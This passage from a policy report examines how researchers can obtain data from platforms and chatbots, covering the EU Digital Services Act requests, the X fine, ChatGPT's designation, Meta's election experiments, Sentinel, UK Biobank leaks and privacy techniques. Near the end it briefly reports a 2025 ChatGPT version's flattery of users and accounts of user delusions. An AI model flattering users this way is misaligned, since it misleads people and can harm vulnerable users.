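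The company must provide the documentation needed to understand the data, such as codebooks, along with the data itself. It can't add conditions on how researchers store or analyse the data if these would hinder the research, unless the regulator included them in the request. The researchers must publish their results but usually can't publish the data, so other researchers may find the results hard to check.

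### The first year of requests

Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a third researcher, from two Dutch universities, applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Paid influencers and political live streams on TikTok had seemingly given some candidates an unfair boost in Romania's 2024 presidential election, and the team wanted to measure this. They asked for posts that TikTok's research interface didn't reliably supply, and for non-public data such as reported content and internal guidelines for moderators.

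The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi report that they failed on five of the seven criteria. The regulator found that they had not:

- proved that they qualified as researchers;
- said enough about their independence from commercial interests;
- shown that they could keep the data secure and confidential;
- justified the data and the period they had requested;
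- explained what they would publish, given the need to protect personal data.

All three applicants worked at universities, and two had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should operate. They failed to prove their status because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply, but Irish law governed the whole procedure. Their security plans were of a kind that funding bodies had accepted in the past.

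Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, when they were asking a public authority for a legal decision that a company could challenge in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also accept that sensitive data calls for strict safeguards. That seems right about security plans, but rejecting proof of employment because of its language does not protect anyone's privacy, and a regulator could ask for a translation instead. The advice also favours large universities, since a small research group may have no legal department.

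Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media companies, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In mid-September, Bruns wrote in his notes on Weller's lecture that regulators had still not approved any applications.

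The regulators had not necessarily rejected all 49. But the normal limit of 80 working days had passed by then, even for an application submitted on 19 May. Each applicant should have had a decision unless the regulator had taken extra time or the applicant had withdrawn. Weller described regulators going back to applicants several times before considering approval, which suggests that extra time was common. Delays are also more likely because Ireland's regulator has to handle most of the work for the whole EU.

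Researchers have had more success with public data, though their success depends heavily on the company. Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Researchers whose applications are approved can still receive poor data. Goanta and Iamnitchi describe TikTok's research interface as incomplete and full of bugs. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that both TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data.

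### Has AlgorithmWatch obtained Google's data?

One of the 49 applications probably came from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and campaign group. It wants to know whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, are taking readers away from news sites. AlgorithmWatch says in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* that it sent a request to the German regulator in the first week of the new rules. It asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary.

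Sources disagree about whether regulators had approved any applications by mid-September. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, wrote on 4 September that AlgorithmWatch "is already using" its access as a vetted researcher to study the question. AlgorithmWatch could not have had that access if regulators had approved no applications by 16 September.

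Vermeulen and Lemoine probably mistook a pending request for a successful one. AlgorithmWatch's own announcement describes only a request. Weller was in a good position to know about an approval because her institute advises applicants, although her statement comes from another person's notes. The regulator would also have to publish a summary of any approved request on the portal. On this evidence, AlgorithmWatch had asked for Google's data but had not received it by mid-September.

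This was also the group's second attempt. It had filed its first request, about chatbots and the European elections, on 17 February 2024, when paragraph 4 was supposed to take effect. The detailed rules arrived 20 months later, long after the elections.

### The decision against X

The Commission has enforced the right to public data more firmly. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Of that, €40 million was for failing to give researchers access. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists the other two violations as a paid blue checkmark that misled users and an inadequate public archive of advertisements.

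The reasoning became public in January 2026, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released a partly redacted copy of the decision. Marsh and Seiling (2026) analysed it in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Marsh is not neutral, because he works for AlgorithmWatch, whose own request for data X had refused, but the details come from the Commission's investigation and X's internal documents.

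For the first five months after paragraph 12 took effect, X had no set process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024, its acceptance rate was 4.7%. Three employees worked on the applications part-time. X sometimes took more than a month to reply but required applicants to answer its questions within two weeks. It would also ask for more information on one point and then reject the application on another.

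A low acceptance rate could simply mean that most applicants didn't qualify. The Commission's answer was that X had applied the wrong tests:

- X rejected researchers based outside the EU, but paragraph 12 requires only that the research contribute to understanding risks in the EU.
- It rejected people who had no institution behind them, although the law demands an affiliation only for non-public data.
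- It steered rejected applicants towards paid access, which cost at least $5,000 a month for equivalent data. The Commission concluded that such charges unlawfully restrict research.
- It read "systemic risks" too narrowly.

X's reading of systemic risk would have excluded much ordinary research. For example, an American researcher might want to collect posts about elections in several countries to see how propagandists could target European voters. X would have objected that the project studies how people misuse the network rather than how the network works, and that some of the posts have nothing to do with the EU. The Commission replied that systemic risk covers a network's use and content as well as its design, and that researchers may need data from elsewhere to understand what is happening in Europe.

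The Commission also told X to stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping public data. Researchers don't need X's permission before they start, because waiting for it could cause the "undue delay" that the law prohibits. X can still block a scraper it doesn't recognise, and the researcher would then have to show that they are eligible. The decision should remove the threat of a lawsuit against eligible researchers for breaching X's terms. It applies directly only to X, but other designated companies now know how the Commission interprets the law.

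In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting these failings and gave the company six months to carry it out. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the plan includes free data for researchers. MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted the plan even though the board of national regulators had found it inadequate overall. The deadline is in January 2027, so it is too early to judge the plan by what researchers receive.

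### What the rules will cover at ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which made it the first generative AI service under the DSA's strictest rules. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce ChatGPT's systemic risks, pay for yearly audits and answer researchers' requests for data.

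The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the DSA has no category for AI services. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can search the web as well as converse, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. But ChatGPT answers many messages without searching, and it is unclear whether the new duties cover those chats.

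OpenAI could argue that researchers have no legal right to data from ChatGPT's chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging, so one app can contain both a regulated service and an unregulated one. But the Commission's decision on ChatGPT doesn't appear to separate its functions. The DSA also requires companies to assess risks from their service's "related systems", and the same model writes the chats and summarises the search results. A single conversation can move between chat and search, which would make a strict separation awkward in practice.

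If the rules cover only searches, researchers studying people in distress could obtain only the conversations in which ChatGPT looked something up. They could miss cases like the invented one of the woman told to stop taking her antidepressants, since ChatGPT might have given that advice without searching the web. The conversations they could obtain are unlikely to be typical, because people probably search more often when they want facts than when they want company. A rate calculated from those conversations could be badly wrong for ChatGPT as a whole.

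Even under the narrow reading, researchers could ask how ChatGPT chooses and ranks its sources, and how often people click through to them. They could also ask for OpenAI's tests of measures that apply to searches.

Paragraph 12 may be less useful for studying ChatGPT than for studying X, because ChatGPT conversations are private by default and researchers have no stream of public posts to collect. It could be most valuable for protecting researchers who test the chatbot. If the reasoning in the X decision applied to OpenAI, the company could not enforce its ban on automatic extraction against eligible researchers. But that reasoning may not protect a researcher who sends ChatGPT 30,000 questions. The X decision concerned posts that already existed, so it didn't settle whether an answer generated on request counts as "publicly accessible".

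OpenAI could challenge the designation in court, but Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando both lost such challenges in the EU's General Court and have appealed (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Amazon briefly won the right to delay publishing information about advertisers while its case continued, but a higher court overturned that decision. OpenAI would therefore probably have to comply during any lawsuit.

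Coimisiún na Meán would decide a paragraph 4 request for ChatGPT data. If a team applied in early January, the ordinary deadline would fall around the start of May. Given the record so far, OpenAI's data is unlikely to reach a researcher that quickly.

### Britain and the United States

Britain has not yet created a similar right, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to set up a system through which researchers could get data to study online safety. A taskforce of researchers, regulators, funders and civil society groups spent a year considering how this access should work, and planned to launch its final report on 9 September 2026. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, described its conclusions the day before.

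The taskforce recommends developing three routes together, because each supplies different data. For scraping, it wants clearer guidance from regulators soon and, later, legal protection for public-interest research. For data donation, it wants a standard process to replace the current patchwork, and eventually a way for volunteers to share their data continuously. The disorganised files that Uber sent its drivers show why that would help.

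The most ambitious proposal is an independent intermediary, created by law, that would give researchers access to company data they can't get through scraping or donation. Researchers would not have to negotiate with each company. Who would run it, who would pay and how it would work are still undecided, so the taskforce suggests building it in stages. The taskforce's report is about social media, and a system designed for posts and feeds might need considerable changes to handle private chatbot conversations.

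Boutopoulou illustrates the lack of access with Meta's August 2026 agreement to introduce new protections for American teenagers, including default time limits. The agreement was part of a settlement that still needed a court's approval. The British government expects similar protections for British users. If Meta introduces them, researchers in Britain will have no legal right to the data that would show whether teenagers spend less time on Instagram or switch the limits off.

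The United States has no general law that gives researchers access to company data. Senators from both parties have reintroduced a bill that would do this, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but it has not become law. American researchers mostly rely on voluntary programmes, lawsuits and their own tests.

American researchers can, however, use European law. Neither route in Article 40 requires researchers to live in the EU, but the research must be about risks there. An American university team could in principle obtain data about ChatGPT's European users that it has no legal right to obtain about users in its own city. Its findings might apply fairly well to Americans if the product is the same in both places, but OpenAI sometimes offers different features or safeguards in different countries.

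### What companies and free-speech critics object to

While the EU was drawing up its rules, companies argued that their data is highly sensitive, that researchers would handle it carelessly, and that researchers should be responsible for any misuse. Weller replied in her lecture that the same companies regularly sell such data. Her reply is convincing for public posts, since anyone who pays $5,000 a month can collect them from X.

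That reply is much less convincing for non-public data. OpenAI doesn't sell its users' conversations about suicide, and the people who wrote them never agreed to let a researcher read them. The Cambridge Analytica case also shows that the fear of misuse has some basis. A better reply is that the regulator checks the applicant's security and can insist that the data never leave a controlled environment. These safeguards frustrated Goanta and Iamnitchi, but they are hard to loosen much because they are also the best answer to the companies' objection.

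American politicians object that the rules are a route to censorship. When the House Republicans released the X decision, they called it "the EU's full secret censorship decision", and they later published a 160-page report on the same theme. Some of their claims are mistaken. The Commission has to publish a version of such decisions, so this one would not have stayed secret. The report also suggested that researchers wanted X's internal data, but the part of the fine about researcher access concerned only what anyone can see on the site. Marsh and Seiling treat the whole campaign as misinformation.

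A more serious version of the argument is consistent with an accurate reading of the law. The DSA requires companies to reduce risks to "civic discourse", and its preamble describes researchers' findings as valuable input for enforcement. AlgorithmWatch openly hopes that such research will lead to action against companies. A study that finds a lot of misleading but lawful political speech on X could therefore add to the pressure on X to suppress that speech.

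But the worry is mainly about what regulators may demand of companies once they have the evidence, and that power comes from other parts of the DSA. Ending researchers' access would leave that power in place and make it harder for outsiders to check how regulators use it. The DSA also counts harm to freedom of expression as a systemic risk, and researchers can request archives of moderated posts. A researcher who suspected that X was removing lawful conservative opinions to please the Commission would need those records to prove it.

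## What would systematic access to data add, and at what cost?

The Digital Services Act lets researchers request company data, but they still have to work out which data would answer their questions. For a chatbot, the most useful starting point would be a random sample, in which every conversation has the same chance of appearing. News stories, incident reports and donated logs come mostly from people who had trouble. A random sample would also include conversations that went well, so researchers could use it to estimate how often conversations go wrong.

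*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, calls the lack of such figures the "use case information gap". In 2024, testers found that chatbots often gave wrong information about American elections, and Google soon stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions. Outsiders didn't know how many people had been asking Gemini about elections, so they couldn't judge whether the block prevented a lot of misinformation or mainly made it harder for people to inform themselves.

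### Counting a rare harm

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 10,000. The chance that a random sample of n conversations contains no such advice is:

chance of finding none = (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If a harm occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no cases, so a careful researcher could easily find nothing. A sample of one million would contain about 100 cases, with a standard deviation of about √100, or 10. The count would usually fall between 80 and 120, so researchers could estimate the rate to within about 20%. Halving that margin would take four million conversations. The 20 million that a court ordered OpenAI to give the New York Times' lawyers would contain about 2,000 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4%.

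Researchers would need larger samples to study small groups of users. If teenagers wrote 5% of the million conversations and got dangerous advice at the same rate as everyone else, the sample would contain only about five cases involving teenagers, too few to show whether they were at greater risk than adults.

These margins also assume that researchers recognise every case. In practice, software would have to pick out conversations for people to read. Suppose it flags 5,000 of the million, and clinicians confirm 80 of them as dangerous. The clinicians then read 10,000 of the unflagged conversations and find nothing. Up to about three in 10,000 unflagged conversations could still be dangerous, or roughly 300 missed cases among the 995,000. The true total could be from 80 to about 380. Clinicians could narrow this range by concentrating on conversations that the software almost flagged.

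### From a rate to a cause

Even a precise rate wouldn't show whether the advice injured anyone. Researchers would need to compare people who got dangerous replies with similar people who got safe ones, and track both groups' health over time.

Chatbots make such a comparison easier in one respect, because two people in similar states can get different answers by chance. If the people who got worse answers later had worse health on average, the answers would be a plausible cause. But people in worse health may also write in ways that lead to worse answers. A company could get stronger evidence by introducing a new safeguard for a random half of its users first.

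Either kind of study would have to be large. Suppose 2% of distressed people who get a safe reply go into hospital within a month, compared with 3% of those who get a dangerous one. A study would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous reply, researchers would have to search about 38 million conversations to find 3,800 such conversations, and then get a health record for each person.

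The Center for Humane Technology wants data that tracks an anonymous user across many sessions, shows the influence of features such as memory, and can be linked to health or loneliness scores. AI companies could supply the data on sessions and features, but the scores would have to come from users or their doctors.

### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside academics study cause and effect on its services by running experiments on Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose the other 15 (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

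The researchers randomly assigned users to see either their normal feed or an altered one, and surveyed them several times. To prevent anyone from choosing the most convenient result afterwards, they registered their plans in advance. Meta's staff handled the individual data, while the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. The experiments included the following:

- Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the algorithm's choice of posts with the newest posts first. People spent much less time on both services and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly over three months.
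- *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that the researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. This had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims.
- *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) describes removing political advertisements for six weeks from the feeds of randomly chosen users, in a study of 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. The researchers detected no effects.
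- Other users stayed off Facebook altogether for six weeks. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *US 2020 Election Study*, their score on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations compared with people who had left for only one week.

The last effect is tiny for any one person. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had stayed away longer would have the better score about 52% of the time. A study would need roughly 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and a study that large is hard to arrange without a company's help.

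The results on polarisation are good evidence that changing one person's feed for a few months before an election has little effect on their political attitudes. They don't show what would happen if Meta changed everyone's feed for years, since the participants' friends still used the ordinary version. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the findings as further evidence that the company's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. The journal Science, which had published three of the first four papers, objected to his interpretation.

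### Independence by permission

Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed more than 500 hours of the project's meetings, told Hendrix in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023) that the studies were trustworthy. But he described the academics' freedom as "independence by permission" and did not think other projects should copy the arrangement.

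The academics took no money from Meta, but Meta paid for the research and could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It also wouldn't let them design new features that might reduce polarisation. Because they couldn't search the raw data, they had to know what to ask for. Meta refused one team's request for data on who followed whom. After a journal had accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have used a different kind of network data, which another team had. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a lack of candour. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything.

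Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, which was an innocent reason to start with them. But the first headlines were favourable to Meta, and the advertising paper appeared more than five years after the election.

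Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues later raised a more basic problem in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Some were in force while Guess and colleagues compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm, but their paper did not report them.

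Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithm's feed than in the newest-first feed. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall, and it lasted throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm's advantage would have been about 22%:

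1 − (1 − 0.409) ÷ (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.22

This is only a rough correction, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods don't match exactly. Guess and colleagues had also warned that a different ranking system might give different results, but the experiment can't show how the newest-first feed would have compared with the algorithm Meta normally used. Bagchi and colleagues could raise the problem only because Meta had shared a second dataset, which it hadn't updated since 2022.

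The same thing could easily happen in a study of chatbots. If OpenAI updated its model halfway through a three-month experiment, researchers might credit a safeguard with an improvement the update caused. They would need a dated record of every significant change, including temporary ones. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* argues that companies shouldn't decide when to disclose such changes, and notes that Meta had no similar partnership for the 2024 election.

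### Sentinel: sending questions to the data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more permanent way to study data that it doesn't hold. Its Sentinel System monitors the safety of medicines using the records of insurers and other health care organisations. The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* explains that each organisation keeps its own data in a common format and controls access to it.

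To investigate a suspected side effect, Sentinel's operations centre writes a program that counts how many people took the drug and how many of them then had the problem. According to Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Protects Privacy & Security*, the centre sends the program to each organisation, which runs it and can choose whether to return the results. The organisations normally send back only totals. If a question requires individual patients' records, they first remove names and other direct identifiers.

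According to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*, the system is still adding data to the records of about 138.7 million people. Since 2016, 123 of Sentinel's drug studies have contributed to FDA regulatory action or discussion. Sentinel shows that a regulator can study a very large population without putting everyone's records in one place.

This would be harder to do with chatbots. Insurers record drugs and diagnoses with standard codes, but no code marks a dangerous reply. The program would need a classifier, and people would have to check it for mistakes at every company. An insurer's records can also show both a prescription and a later hospital admission, while an AI company has only the conversation. A Sentinel for chatbots could compare how often different companies' products gave dangerous advice, but it couldn't show what happened to the users.

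OpenAI would also have a conflict of interest that Sentinel mostly avoids, because the insurers that run Sentinel's programs don't make the drugs. OpenAI would be running a program to find faults in its own product, so someone independent would need to check that it had used all the relevant data. OpenAI also shouldn't be free to withhold a bad result.

### UK Biobank: asking people first

UK Biobank follows the health of half a million British volunteers who agreed to share their genetic, medical and lifestyle data with approved researchers. More than 22,000 researchers have used the data, contributing to over 18,000 publications (Rocher and Morley, 2026, *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*). A similar study of chatbot users could link their conversations to their health over many years, which neither Sentinel nor an AI company can do.

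From 2012, researchers could download UK Biobank's data, with participants' names and addresses removed, after signing a contract on how to use it. UK Biobank later built an online platform for analysing the data, and made it the normal way to access the data in 2024. But some researchers accidentally published participants' data along with their computer code. In March 2026, the Guardian reported dozens of such leaks, one of which included hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people.

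Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes how a reporter found one volunteer's hospital records using their month and year of birth and details of a major operation. The volunteer had supplied these details, so the test doesn't show that a stranger could identify the person behind every record. But a relative or colleague might know them too. Month and year of birth narrow 400,000 people born over roughly three decades to about a thousand, and details of an operation can easily identify one of them.

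In April 2026, UK Biobank found three listings offering its data for sale on a Chinese shopping site. In two cases, the hospitals' lead researchers said that people not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account to export the data. The platform had rules against downloading participants' records, but nobody checked every file that left it. UK Biobank (2026) believes that nobody bought the data. It wrote to every participant, closed the platform, and said the platform would reopen only once there was a system for checking what researchers take out.

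Checking files by hand is expensive. UK Biobank estimates that it would need about 80 full-time staff to do this for the nearly 5,000 people who use its platform each month, so it is developing software to do the checks.

Chat logs would be even harder to protect. UK Biobank withholds free text from clinical notes because it could indirectly identify someone, but a chat log is almost entirely free text.

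### Designs for sharing AI data

| Design | What researchers get | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure research room | Conversations they can study but not take away | Showing how a harm develops, and testing different definitions | Staff must check everything that leaves |
| Queries that return totals | Counts from each company | Estimating rates and comparing products | Researchers can't read the conversations to find errors |
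| Donation at scale | Volunteers' chat histories, with health data if they agree | Following people over time | Volunteers differ from other users |
| Public reporting scheme | People's accounts of problems | Finding new harms early | No denominator |

The Center for Humane Technology wants AI companies to build a shared query system so that researchers can ask all of them the same question. A company that cooperates alone may look worse than competitors that don't, and a shared system would remove that reason to refuse.

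Totals can still expose individuals. Suppose one query shows that 12 users in a small town discussed suicide, and a second query that leaves out everyone born on 3 May 1961 shows 11. Anyone who knows the only user with that birthday now knows that this person discussed suicide. Differential privacy, one of the protections Nicholas discusses, prevents this by adding a random number to each total. The operator chooses a setting called ε (epsilon), with smaller values giving more privacy. In a common version, 95% of the random numbers lie within 3/ε of zero.

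With ε at 0.5, the noise usually changes a count by no more than six. A true total of 12 would probably come out between 6 and 18, whereas a total of 12,000 would hardly change. The same noise would make a count of five harmed teenagers almost useless. The operator would also have to limit repeated queries, because averaging the answers would gradually reveal the true number.

The Center for Humane Technology also wants to pursue data donation because it could begin without the companies' cooperation. Nicholas proposes that companies build a tool that lets users share their history with approved researchers and later withdraw permission. Neutral outsiders could approve the projects, and a company would have no right to block findings that hurt its brand. The company could reduce selection bias by inviting a random sample of users and publishing how those who agreed differed from those who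 declined.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a problem, and the organisers would look for patterns in the reports and act on them. The scheme is modelled on America's vaccine reporting system, where a single report proves little but an unusual number of similar reports prompts an investigation. Doctors first noticed cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and researchers later used the reports to show that the risk was concentrated in younger men.

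Looking for patterns across complaints is the important part. America's Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks, which must answer them, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from studying the complaints as a whole. They also contrast two problems with ChatGPT in 2025. In April, users flooded social media with examples of a new version's flattery, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week after the complaints began. Accounts of delusions that had developed over weeks appeared on Reddit at about the same time, but drew no comparably decisive response. The delusions were a harder problem to fix, but they were also harder to show in a screenshot that people would find funny.

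If OpenAI ran such a scheme, it could match reports to its updates and fix faults, but it could also ignore the reports. An independent body could publish what it found, though it would know much less about the system. Neither could calculate a rate from the reports alone, so the designs would be most useful together. If 40 people reported that a chatbot had told them to stop taking antidepressants, researchers could use a query to count how often this happened, then ask volunteers for their chat histories and health records to study the consequences.

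### Secrecy, consent and chilled use

Companies worry that competitors could use leaked conversations to copy their products. Nicholas cites a 2023 project in which Berkeley researchers trained a model on 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations for about $300. They used GPT-4 to score the answers and estimated that their model was about 90% as good as ChatGPT. That estimate was probably generous, but a million-conversation sample would be 14 times as large, so the concern is reasonable. It justifies keeping the conversations in a secure room, but it is a poor reason to refuse a query that returns only a total.

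Consent is a harder problem, because asking for it can bias a random sample. Suppose 0.15% of users are suicidal, and 10% of them agree to share their conversations, compared with 20% of everyone else. The measured share would be only about 0.075%, half the true share. Sampling without asking avoids this error, but strangers may then read conversations that users never expected them to see. Even a user who agrees can't consent for the friends and relatives mentioned in the chat. Queries that return only totals seem the best compromise for measuring rates, while anyone who wants to read long personal histories should ask first.

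Chatbot conversations may not be private even when researchers have no access to them. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI pays people to read users' chats. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of 42 chatbot services and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine sent users' exact words. These practices don't justify another intrusion, but they make it harder for a company to argue that its users' privacy rules out all research.

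Access can also favour researchers companies already know. Wagner noted that the Meta project drew on scholars from an earlier partnership, whom a critic could call pre-vetted. These scholars could afford to refuse Meta's money because they had other funds for assistants and publicity, which researchers in many countries don't have. The Center for Humane Technology adds that researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results. A public body that approved projects and paid for secure access would reduce both problems.

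Finally, people may stop confiding in chatbots if they think researchers will read what they write. Nicholas warns that they could miss out on useful help. Self-censorship would also distort the evidence, because a fall in conversations about suicide might mean only that suicidal people had become more careful about what they wrote.

### Conversations the company cannot read

On 13 May 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that uses special hardware to process users' conversations with its AI so that the company can't read them. Christakis (2026) argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that this protects people much better than a promise does. A company can't easily pass such a conversation to the police, surrender it to a court or lose it in a data breach. People need this protection, since the publishers suing OpenAI requested 20 million conversations and then demanded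 another 108 million.

But as Christakis points out, a company that can't read a conversation can't notice that a user is in danger. It also can't give researchers a sample of conversations. Outsiders could still test the chatbot with simulated users, and people could still report problems or donate any copies they had kept. The hardware might also produce totals with random noise added, without revealing individual chats, though it would need a classifier that outsiders had checked on readable conversations.

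Private modes could also make the remaining data misleading. Suppose half of all conversations about suicide moved to a private mode, while most other conversations did not. The rate of these conversations in the readable logs would fall by about half, even if just as many people were in danger.
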